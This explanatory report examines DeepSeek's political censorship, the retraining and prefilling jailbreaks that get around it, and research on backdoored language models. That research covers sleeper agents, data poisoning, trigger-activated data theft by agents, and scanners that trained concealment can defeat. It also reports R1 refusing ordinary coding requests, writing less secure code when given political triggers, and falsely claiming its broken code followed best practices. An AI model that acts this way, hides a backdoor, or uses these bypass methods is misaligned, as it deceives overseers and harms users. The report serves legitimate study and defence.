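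Some of R1's answers also mislead by omission. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports two answers DeepSeek gave when asked why China had imprisoned Zhang Zhan, a journalist who documented the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan. In nearly identical words, both praised China's judiciary as independent and warned against disinformation, and neither named her.

### CAISI's count of narratives

According to Daily Security Review, CAISI asked models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It had a list of CCP narratives for the questions, and a model's score is the average percentage of those narratives that its answers agree with. A bare refusal should therefore score zero. The score can't be compared with Promptfoo's 85%, which is the share of questions R1 failed to answer properly.

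Ticong reported that V3.1 agreed with 5% of the Chinese government narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so DeepSeek's filter can't have caused the difference.

NIST's "four times" figure describes the DeepSeek models as a group, and the gap for V3.1 depends on the language. In Chinese, V3.1 endorsed 12% of the listed narratives, four to six times the American models' 2 to 3%. In English it endorsed 5%, only about twice their rate, so an English-speaking user would see a smaller gap than fourfold.

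Ratios are also unstable when the lower rate is only a few percent, so the difference in percentage points is safer to quote. With rounding, a published 5% could be anything from 4.5 to 5.5%, and a published 2% anything from 1.5 to 2.5%, so the ratio between them could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7. American models may have scored above zero because they really repeat a few of the claims, or because the scoring sometimes mistakes a neutral description for agreement. If scoring errors added two points to every model's rate, the true ratio would be far higher than the published one, but the difference in points would stay the same.

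In December 2025, CAISI ran the test again for its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the narratives in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned that these scores can't be compared with V3.1's because it had added both questions and narratives since September, so Kimi's score in Chinese, though about twice V3.1's, doesn't show that it is twice as censored. For example, suppose a model agrees with 12 of 100 narratives. If the testers add 50 more and it agrees with 27 of those, its score rises to 39 out of 150, or 26%, without any change in the model.

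The models in the December test can be compared with each other because they all faced the same list. Kimi scored about the same as R1-0528 in Chinese and lower in English. CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* had cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai soon after the update came out, showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek version so far and gave more stock answers than its predecessors. DeepSeek's political training had therefore become stricter between January and May 2025.

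CAISI published no narrative score with its 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, so its measurements don't show whether the trend continued.

### How far retraining removes it

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 in February 2025 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. According to *R1dacted*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and built a set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reported in the model's description, *R1 1776*, that people and language models had judged its answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions, and that it matched the original's scores in mathematics and reasoning. The *R1dacted* team then tested it on their 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers.

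Few users could afford to retrain a model of 671 billion parameters, but there were cheaper ways around the censorship. R1 skips its reasoning when it gives a stock answer, so the same team started the reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking" and repeated them until the model continued. It then answered 97.86% of the censored prompts. Webster got past the censorship by asking for fiction or by asking the same question about another authoritarian country. He speculated that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities.

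R1 could still answer questions about censored subjects because training had not removed the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that fine-tuning censored Chinese models on general examples of honest answers made them more truthful about those subjects. Including a few worked examples in the prompt also helped. The strongest methods that needed no retraining worked on R1-0528 too.

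Uncensored answers aren't necessarily accurate. *R1dacted* used two OpenAI models to judge whether R1 1776 or the jailbroken original answered 600 prompts more accurately. GPT-4.1 preferred the original in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%, both well beyond chance. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 identified both claims as false. The judges were language models, which also make mistakes, but the example suggests that training a model to speak freely about dissidents can also train it to invent heroic details about their lives.

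Compressing a retrained model can also bring back its censorship. Companies often store a model's weights with less numerical precision, which is called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision and found that it refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive subjects. The same model with its weights rounded to 8 bits refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been testing the full-precision version while selling access to the rounded one, and Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. The retraining had probably changed the weights only slightly, and rounding reversed some of those changes. Anyone who downloads a compressed copy of a decensored model has reason to test that copy.

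These tests mostly looked for refusals and stock answers, but a model can stop giving those without becoming neutral. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that versions of DeepSeek with the refusals edited out still gave answers shaped by what Chinese officials call public opinion guidance, which means choosing and framing information as well as withholding it. The study covered models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of such guidance. It is qualitative, so it shows that the guidance exists but not how often users would encounter it. Framing is also harder to score than refusals, because testers have to agree on what a neutral account would say.

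### Positions that nobody asked for

CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, has the clearest numbers on how often Chinese models insert China's official positions unprompted. It asked the models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some stopped answering the question and recited those positions, occasionally without mentioning the country they were asked about. Kimi did this in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. It made no difference whether the country was friendly to China or a democracy.

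European governments have found similar answers. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reported that DeepSeek was fairly neutral about Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991, but became more evasive and ideological as the questions moved closer to the present. CEPA, an American think tank on European security, noted that when the Estonians asked about the killings of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". An intelligence service has reasons to warn about foreign technology, but anyone can check these findings by asking the model the same questions.

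These insertions don't establish that DeepSeek set out to influence foreigners. The *R1dacted* experiment suggests they could have arisen by accident, since a model trained on stock answers about Taiwan also began to censor other sensitive Chinese subjects. A model that has learned to recite slogans in response to the words "human rights" may do so whichever country the question is about, which fits CEIAS's finding that the topic triggers the slogans. A developer trying to persuade a Kenyan or Peruvian reader would be unlikely to insert an irrelevant paragraph about China's sovereignty. Subtle framing of the kind that Colville and colleagues describe would work better, but it is the form with the least numerical evidence.

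### Whether anyone's mind changed

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether answers from R1 or any other Chinese model changed people's political beliefs. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) comes closest. Its participants talked for three rounds with the same polite model, labeled with different national origins. The label made no difference to how persuasive the model was. People apparently did not discount arguments they thought came from a Chinese model, so telling users where a model comes from may do little to protect them.

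But every participant got the same underlying model, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of DeepSeek's actual answers. According to the paper, people might become warier if a model made false claims or argued for something that would benefit its home country. R1 does both when it recites Chinese government narratives, in a tone that Webster called over-the-top and nationalistic, and these answers may well put readers off.

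Omission could matter more than persuasion. A student who asks about Zhang Zhan and reads only about judicial independence may not realise that anything is missing, so an experiment would have to test what students know afterwards as well as what they believe. It would also have to account for how many people ask chatbots such questions. Using DeepSeek to write propaganda is a separate risk, because the user chooses the message and the model's own slant hardly matters.

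## The fear of hidden backdoors

Anyone who asks R1 about Taiwan can see the slant in its answer, but a backdoor would stay hidden until a trigger appeared, so a user could test R1 for months without finding it. Researchers have shown that a developer can train such behaviour into a model and that ordinary safety tests can miss it. But nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a planted backdoor in any DeepSeek model. The nearest thing to evidence is a November 2025 study in which R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive words, and the company that ran it thought the behaviour was unlikely to have been planted deliberately.

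### Three things called a backdoor

People use the word for three different problems, and a check for one of them won't find the others.

Malicious code can come with the model. To run R1, a person downloads the weights and software that uses them to generate text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide a harmful program in the model files or the data attached to them, so that loading the model runs the program. This is ordinary malware, which malware scanners look for. Someone other than DeepSeek could add it to a copy of R1, because the licence lets anyone republish the model.

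DeepSeek's app connects to the internet, so it could send out a user's information regardless of which model it ran. Researchers can look for leaks by taking the app apart and watching its traffic, and they have found serious flaws in the iPhone version.

A developer can train hidden behaviour into a model's weights, the kind of backdoor that people feared in R1. Microsoft calls this model poisoning. Malware scanners don't detect it because the weights file contains only numbers.

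### What a private copy can do

Model weights can't open a network connection by themselves, so a copy of R1 on an offline computer can't send anyone's secrets to China, whatever DeepSeek trained into it. It also can't read documents it isn't given, change itself, or tell the date unless the date is in its input.

A model run locally can still produce text that may do harm elsewhere. If a programmer asks it for a login page and pastes the code into a live website, an attacker could exploit a security flaw in that page without a connection to the programmer's computer.

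The software around an agent's model runs the model's commands directly, so no programmer has to copy them over. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight agent was trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy included a date in 2026 and an extra command that sent data to an outsider. Users then got the same visible answer whether or not the trigger was present, so reading the answers would not have exposed the theft. In earlier work that *SilentCall* cites, keywords made agents use commands disguised as searches to leak what users had told them. Two filtering programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop the leaks.

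A backdoor affects the victim much as agent hijacking does, but the attacker doesn't have to get instructions in front of the agent each time. The instruction is already in the model's weights, and the trigger may be something as ordinary as the year.

### Why researchers think planting is possible

If a model's training examples show normal behaviour except after a certain cue, the model can learn both the rule and the exception. It may not need many examples, since thirty were enough in the *R1dacted* experiment on Taiwan.

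In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built such models on purpose and called them sleeper agents. One trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), other models behaved helpfully during evaluation and turned harmful depending on context, such as the current year in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages). Anthropic then put the models through several kinds of safety training, and the backdoors survived. This is probably because safety training corrects faults that appear during training, and these faults don't appear without the trigger.

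Hubinger's team had planted the backdoors itself, so the experiment shows that hidden behaviour can persist, but not how often companies plant it. There is also some hope of removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such threats, cites later work in which more specialised training weakened backdoors without anyone having to know the trigger.

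Outsiders could also plant a backdoor, because companies train models on text from the public web, and outsiders can put text there. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes an enormous amount of text for a large model. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

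The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each pairing a trigger with gibberish. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half or double the usual amount of text. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models.

Souly and colleagues tested for the backdoor by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly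 and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison 0.27% of one typical training set by editing Wikipedia, a share more than a thousand times larger.

The team also tested a more dangerous backdoor than one that makes a model produce gibberish. They retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the team increased the clean data a hundredfold.

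The study doesn't show that an outsider could plant a working backdoor in a finished product. Souly and colleagues say they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the web text would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test on a model that had learned to switch from English to German on cue, further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. Their largest model was also about a fiftieth of R1's size.

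If the finding does extend to large models, it applies to American developers as much as to Chinese ones, since they all train on text from the same web. It adds little to the case against DeepSeek in particular. A company that wanted a backdoor in its own model would control all the training data and could plant as many documents as it liked.

### CrowdStrike's test of R1's code

The strongest evidence about R1 comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 from the downloaded weights, so no DeepSeek filter could have affected the results.

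The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. Before each task, they gave the model a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant that generates code. They added irrelevant phrases to that sentence, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tried 121 versions of the sentence on all 50 tasks, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

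Without trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, and VentureBeat reported "up to 50% more insecure code". The actual increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, and 27.2% of 250 is 68. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120, and three or four would show gaps this large even if the added phrases had no effect. The five answers to each task also tend to share the same faults, so the effective sample is smaller than 250.

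The finding has more support than this one example, however. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong each led to significantly less secure code. Its list of phrases is consistent with testing each political phrase in 12 versions of the prompt, for a total of 3,000 answers per phrase, which would be enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points. But the company didn't publish an average rate for any of the three or say which statistical test it used.

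CrowdStrike's controls included the phrases "based in the USA" and "run by the Islamic State", which could show whether R1 reacts to Chinese politics in particular or to any country or disreputable group. It also tested two Western open models and the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1. The distilled model showed much the same pattern as R1, often more strongly. CrowdStrike gave no figures for the Islamic State prompts or for how the Western models' code changed after the trigger words, which are the results a sceptic would want first.

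The scoring adds some doubt, because the judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a human annotator checked. If its errors were equally common on prompts with and without triggers, they would have narrowed the measured gap between the two groups, and the true effect would be larger. But the errors would have widened the gap if the judge marked code down because a word like "Uyghur" appeared in it. CrowdStrike didn't report the judge's accuracy separately for the two groups.

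### Sabotage or side effect

Based on these figures, R1 has a behaviour that a trigger sets off and a user would not notice, but it is a backdoor only if someone planted it.

The argument that the flaws were planted rests mostly on motive. R1 writes worse code for groups that Beijing regards as enemies, and some of the flaws would be useful to a spy. CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, with accounts for its members. The site worked but did not check who was logged in, so any visitor could open the administrator's page and read the members' details. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every version had severe flaws, with 35% protecting passwords badly or not at all. The flaws were much milder when CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's site instead.

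The size and kind of the effect count against a deliberate backdoor. Anthropic's sleeper agents behaved normally without the trigger and badly with it, whereas R1 wrote vulnerable code in nearly a fifth of cases without a trigger and in about a quarter with one. A saboteur would gain little from so small a difference, and would also want the code to work so that the victim installs it. In another of CrowdStrike's examples, payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and produced code that wasn't valid in the language it was using, yet told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. Broken code attracts attention, so this example looks more like careless work than a concealed vulnerability.

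CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that a plausible cause was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on one kind of behaviour affects others. If DeepSeek trained R1 to treat Falun Gong and the Uyghurs as objectionable subjects to comply with Chinese content rules, R1 may have learned to associate those words with bad behaviour generally, and then behaved badly when they appeared in a programming task.

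VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability", which implies an intention that CrowdStrike did not claim to have found.

R1's refusals lend some support to the side-effect explanation. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive, turned to the technical side and included a full plan, but its reply was only a one-line apology. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", which is an overly dramatic name for a trained refusal. The refusals do show that political training affects programming tasks, where it serves no purpose.

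The side-effect explanation is more likely on this evidence, though CrowdStrike didn't test it. A researcher could test it without DeepSeek's help by training an open model on political refusals alone and measuring whether its code got worse when prompts contained the same words. If it didn't, suspicion of a planted backdoor would grow.

The cause makes little difference to a Uyghur organisation deciding whether to use R1, because the code R1 wrote for it would be less secure on average either way.

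### What the US removal order cites

The US government has also raised the possibility that something is hidden in the models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products on 24 July 2026, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), and published the order on 20 October. The order, as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". In support, it cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

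Flaws in an app are not evidence about the model's weights, which can run without the app. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the order also advises agencies that have used DeepSeek to monitor their network traffic, log more activity and flag anything unusual. These measures would help catch a leaking app or a malicious program, but would not reveal a model that wrote slightly worse code when its prompt contained certain words.

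Two parallel orders, from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence, give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Officials may have secret evidence, but the words "may contain" read more like a precaution, and DHS has published nothing that supports a stronger reading.

### Looking for triggers in 2026

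In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner that searches a model's weights for planted triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which relies on three regularities in models that researchers had deliberately poisoned.

1. The models remember their poison. Prompting them with the special markers that normally open a conversation can make them recite pieces of their training data, and the examples used to plant the backdoor come out more readily than clean ones.
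2. The trigger changes how the model computes. The trigger tokens attend mostly to one another and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes far less random, because the model is heading for a single fixed reply.
3. Triggers are fuzzy. Part of the phrase, sometimes a single token, can be enough to set off the behaviour, so a searcher doesn't have to guess it exactly.

The scanner collects the recited text, cuts it into suspicious fragments, scores each fragment for the other two signs, and prints a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no retraining and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

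*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 25%. Six models had learned to write insecure code on cue, the kind of backdoor people feared in R1. Their output varies from one request to the next, and the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of them but not all.

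The largest model in the trials had 14 billion parameters, again a small fraction of R1's size. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders can use it on a downloadable Chinese model like R1 but not on closed American models like GPT-5 or Claude.

Other methods have similar gaps. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for traces of the trigger in a model's weights, without running the model. The method identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than a billion parameters. But an attacker who knows the detection rule can train against it. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the traces, the trigger no longer ranked first, although signs of it remained in all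 eight.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that finds phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger. On a copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent, it ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have a good clue that it existed but no proof.

Some triggers are situations, such as the year being 2028, instead of phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal workings, assuming they already knew what the backdoor did. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. Few R1 users could afford to retrain it this way, because it is one of the largest open models.

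A backdoor may be easier to catch when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which a simple detector, reading the model's internal activity, distinguished sleeper agents about to misbehave from the same models acting normally. Given one case of each, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time, without having seen the trigger. The researchers studied backdoors they knew were there, and a real one might produce different internal activity.

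### Why finding nothing proves little

How much a clean scan should reassure anyone depends on how often the scanner would catch a backdoor that was there. Let p be the chance that a model has a backdoor before the scan, and d the chance that the scan detects it. If the scanner never raises false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If a scanner detects 88% of backdoors, as in Microsoft's trials with fixed outputs, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If a skilled developer could hide a backdoor well enough to cut the detection rate to 10%, a clean scan would lower the chance only to about 9%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a concealed, variable backdoor in a model of R1's size, because nobody has tested a scanner on one.

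Trying out prompts is no better if the trigger is arbitrary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. Fuzzy triggers would shorten the search, and a guessable trigger such as "Tibet" would shorten it greatly, which is why CrowdStrike could find its effect.

Two arguments against a planted backdoor are stronger than the fact that nobody has found one. Because DeepSeek published the weights, researchers can keep the January 2025 file and test it with better detection methods as they appear. A backdoor would also be easier and safer to deliver through DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could serve an altered model to a chosen customer for an afternoon and leave the customer with nothing to inspect. These arguments make a backdoor less likely but don't rule one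 out, since a developer might expect never to be caught.

Most of the protections available to users don't depend on knowing whether a model has a hidden backdoor. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, instead of relying on general benchmarks. A company can have a person or another program review the code before installing it, and can limit which addresses an agent may contact and which files it may open. *SilentCall* points to guardrails that check an agent's actions while it runs and need neither the weights nor the training data. These checks can miss things, as the failures of NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard show, but they apply equally to planted commands, instructions hidden in emails and unintentional errors.

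## Data collection and government bans

Governments restricted DeepSeek mainly because it sends user data to China. This was the easiest of the six claims to confirm, because DeepSeek's own privacy policy said it stored users' data on servers in China. It was harder to establish who else could access the data and how well DeepSeek protected it.

### What DeepSeek collects and who can demand it

DeepSeek's hosted service collects account details, chats and technical information about each user's device, such as its model and internet address. South Korea's intelligence service warned in February 2025 that DeepSeek also recorded keyboard input patterns, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reported. People type with fairly distinctive rhythms, so these patterns can help identify a user who hasn't given a name. The agency also said that DeepSeek sent data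 to Chinese servers linked to other companies.

Users' chats are the most sensitive data DeepSeek collects. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten a confidential memo, for example, has to give it the memo. This is also true of American chatbots, but DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law.

Three Chinese laws could oblige DeepSeek to hand over the data it holds. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, subject to an approval procedure. A foreign user would probably never learn of such a request. Moving the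 servers abroad would not remove these duties, because they apply to the company wherever it keeps its files.

China's foreign ministry responded to the first bans by saying that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not address concerns about data demands that Chinese law allows.

American agencies can compel companies to hand over foreigners' data too. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, partly for that reason. But American companies can fight such demands in court, and some have done so publicly.

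No government appears to have published a case of Chinese officials reading a foreign user's DeepSeek chats. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reports that an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was assisting China's military and intelligence operations, but the official offered no public evidence. The argument for the bans therefore rests on the user data that Chinese authorities could obtain.

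### What researchers and regulators found

On 29 January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. Anyone could send it commands from a web browser. Wiz's researchers found a log of more than a million entries, including users' chats in readable text and secret keys for DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder could also have changed or deleted records. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz alerted the company, but Wiz thought others had probably found it too because it was so easy to find.

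A week later NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, published its analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app. Apple's operating system normally stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. DeepSeek had switched this protection off, and the app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network could read it. The app encrypted other data with an outdated method and a key that was the same in every copy, so an attacker who extracted the key once could use it against other users. The Tribune's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek AI over national security concerns* adds that NowSecure found insecure storage of sensitive information, features that could help track users, and connections to infrastructure run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

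These flaws expose users to thieves as well as to the Chinese state. DeepSeek could fix them in an update, but it would still be subject to the National Intelligence Law.

American politicians gave more attention to a third finding, by the security company Feroot. It discovered code in the login page of DeepSeek's website that could connect to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the United States has barred from its market. PYMNTS reports that two members of Congress, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer, cited this research when they introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Other computer experts confirmed that the code was there. Researchers saw no data go to China Mobile in test logins from North America, but they couldn't rule out that this happened for other users.

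The strongest evidence of transfers came from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, because DeepSeek answered its questions. The commission announced in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent. The data sent to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate that sells cloud services, included the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the app's interface, and that it had stopped sending prompts to the company on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts deleted. The investigation did not find that the Chinese state had received them.

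### The main restrictions

Some of the "bans" were orders by privacy regulators against DeepSeek, meant to protect everyone in the country, while others were governments' instructions to their own staff. Commentators often confuse the two. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the American think tank CSIS, lists Italy among the countries that blocked the app on government devices, but Italy's measure was a privacy regulator's order for DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

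| Authority and date | Legal basis | Scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 24 January 2025 | Internal instruction | Personnel, at work and privately | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| Italy's data protection authority, 30 January 2025 | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | DeepSeek's processing of data on people in Italy | Inadequate answers about what it collected and where it kept it |
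| Taiwan, 31 January 2025 | Rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Data leaving the country, and leaks |
| Texas, 31 January 2025 | Governor's order | Government devices | Data harvesting by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Australia, 4 February 2025 | Direction under the government's protective security rules | Federal government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
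| South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries, February 2025 | Ministries' own decisions | Government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| New York, 10 February 2025 | Governor's ban | Devices and networks the state manages | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia, 11 February 2025 | Executive Order 46 | State devices and networks | Chinese access to data, and security flaws |
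| South Korea's privacy regulator, 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | New downloads of the app | Handling and transfer of personal data |
| US Commerce Department, March 2025 | Email to staff | Government devices | Chinese access to sensitive information |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner, 27 June 2025 | GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act | Complaint asking Apple and Google to consider removing the app | Unlawful transfers to China |
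| US Congress, December 2025 | Annual intelligence legislation | Intelligence agencies' systems | Sponsors of earlier bills cited links to the Chinese state |
| US Department of Homeland Security, 24 July 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Chinese access to data, tracking and app flaws |

DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator rejected this, because European data protection law covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU.

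South Korea's commission made more progress by negotiating with DeepSeek, which agreed to suspend new downloads during the commission's investigation. People who already had the app could keep using it. The app returned to the stores on 28 April 2025, after DeepSeek changed how it handled Korean users' data. The ministries had blocked the app separately, and its return did not determine whether those blocks ended.

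The Berlin complaint concerned DeepSeek's transfer of personal data to China. Under the GDPR, a company can send Europeans' data to a country if the EU has judged that the country protects it adequately. Otherwise, the company must guarantee equivalent protection. The EU has made no such judgement about China, and Commissioner Meike Kamp concluded that DeepSeek could offer no convincing guarantee, given Chinese authorities' access to data. In May she had asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from German stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal conditions, and it had done none of these. Her complaint required Apple and Google to review the app and decide whether to remove it.

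In the United States, individual agencies blocked DeepSeek well before Congress acted. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. FedScoop reported that the Pentagon acted after some employees had used the service, and that the Agriculture Department had recorded one attempt to reach it between January and June. That department had blocked DeepSeek along with other public AI sites, using risk ratings from Microsoft. The national bans that followed therefore probably had little effect on what most officials could open at work.

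State governors presented their bans in broader terms. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, warning that the Chinese Communist Party would infiltrate critical infrastructure through "data-harvesting AI", but his order protected only the state's own devices.

### The House committee report and the distillation advisory

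The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat" to national security in a report published on 16 April 2025. It stated as fact that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data" to China through infrastructure connected to a US-designated Chinese military company, and that it covertly manipulates results to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models unlawfully. It also said the model "appears" to run on advanced Nvidia chips, tens of thousands of them reportedly subject to US export restrictions.

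Tests of R1's censorship support the propaganda finding. The data finding is right about China. Its claim about the military company is too strong if it rests on the China Mobile code, because the researchers who examined that code never saw it send an American user's data. DeepSeek says it trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made to comply with the export rules in force at the time.

The committee recommended stronger export controls, action on risks from Chinese models in general, and preparation for surprises in advanced AI. Export controls would not protect the privacy of people using DeepSeek's app.

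The accusation of copying returned in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), they warned that Chinese companies were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models by using their answers in bulk as training data. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Distillation harms the American developers whose models are copied and may help Chinese models catch up, but it doesn't make a model more dangerous to its users. Officials' published reasons for removing DeepSeek from government systems do not include distillation, and the removal order does not name the other five companies.

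### Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a council to judge whether a supplier to the federal government poses a security risk. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the council takes referrals from inside and outside government, reviews public and secret information, and sends a recommendation to the officials responsible for different parts of the executive branch. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies. The government issued its first order under the act in September 2025.

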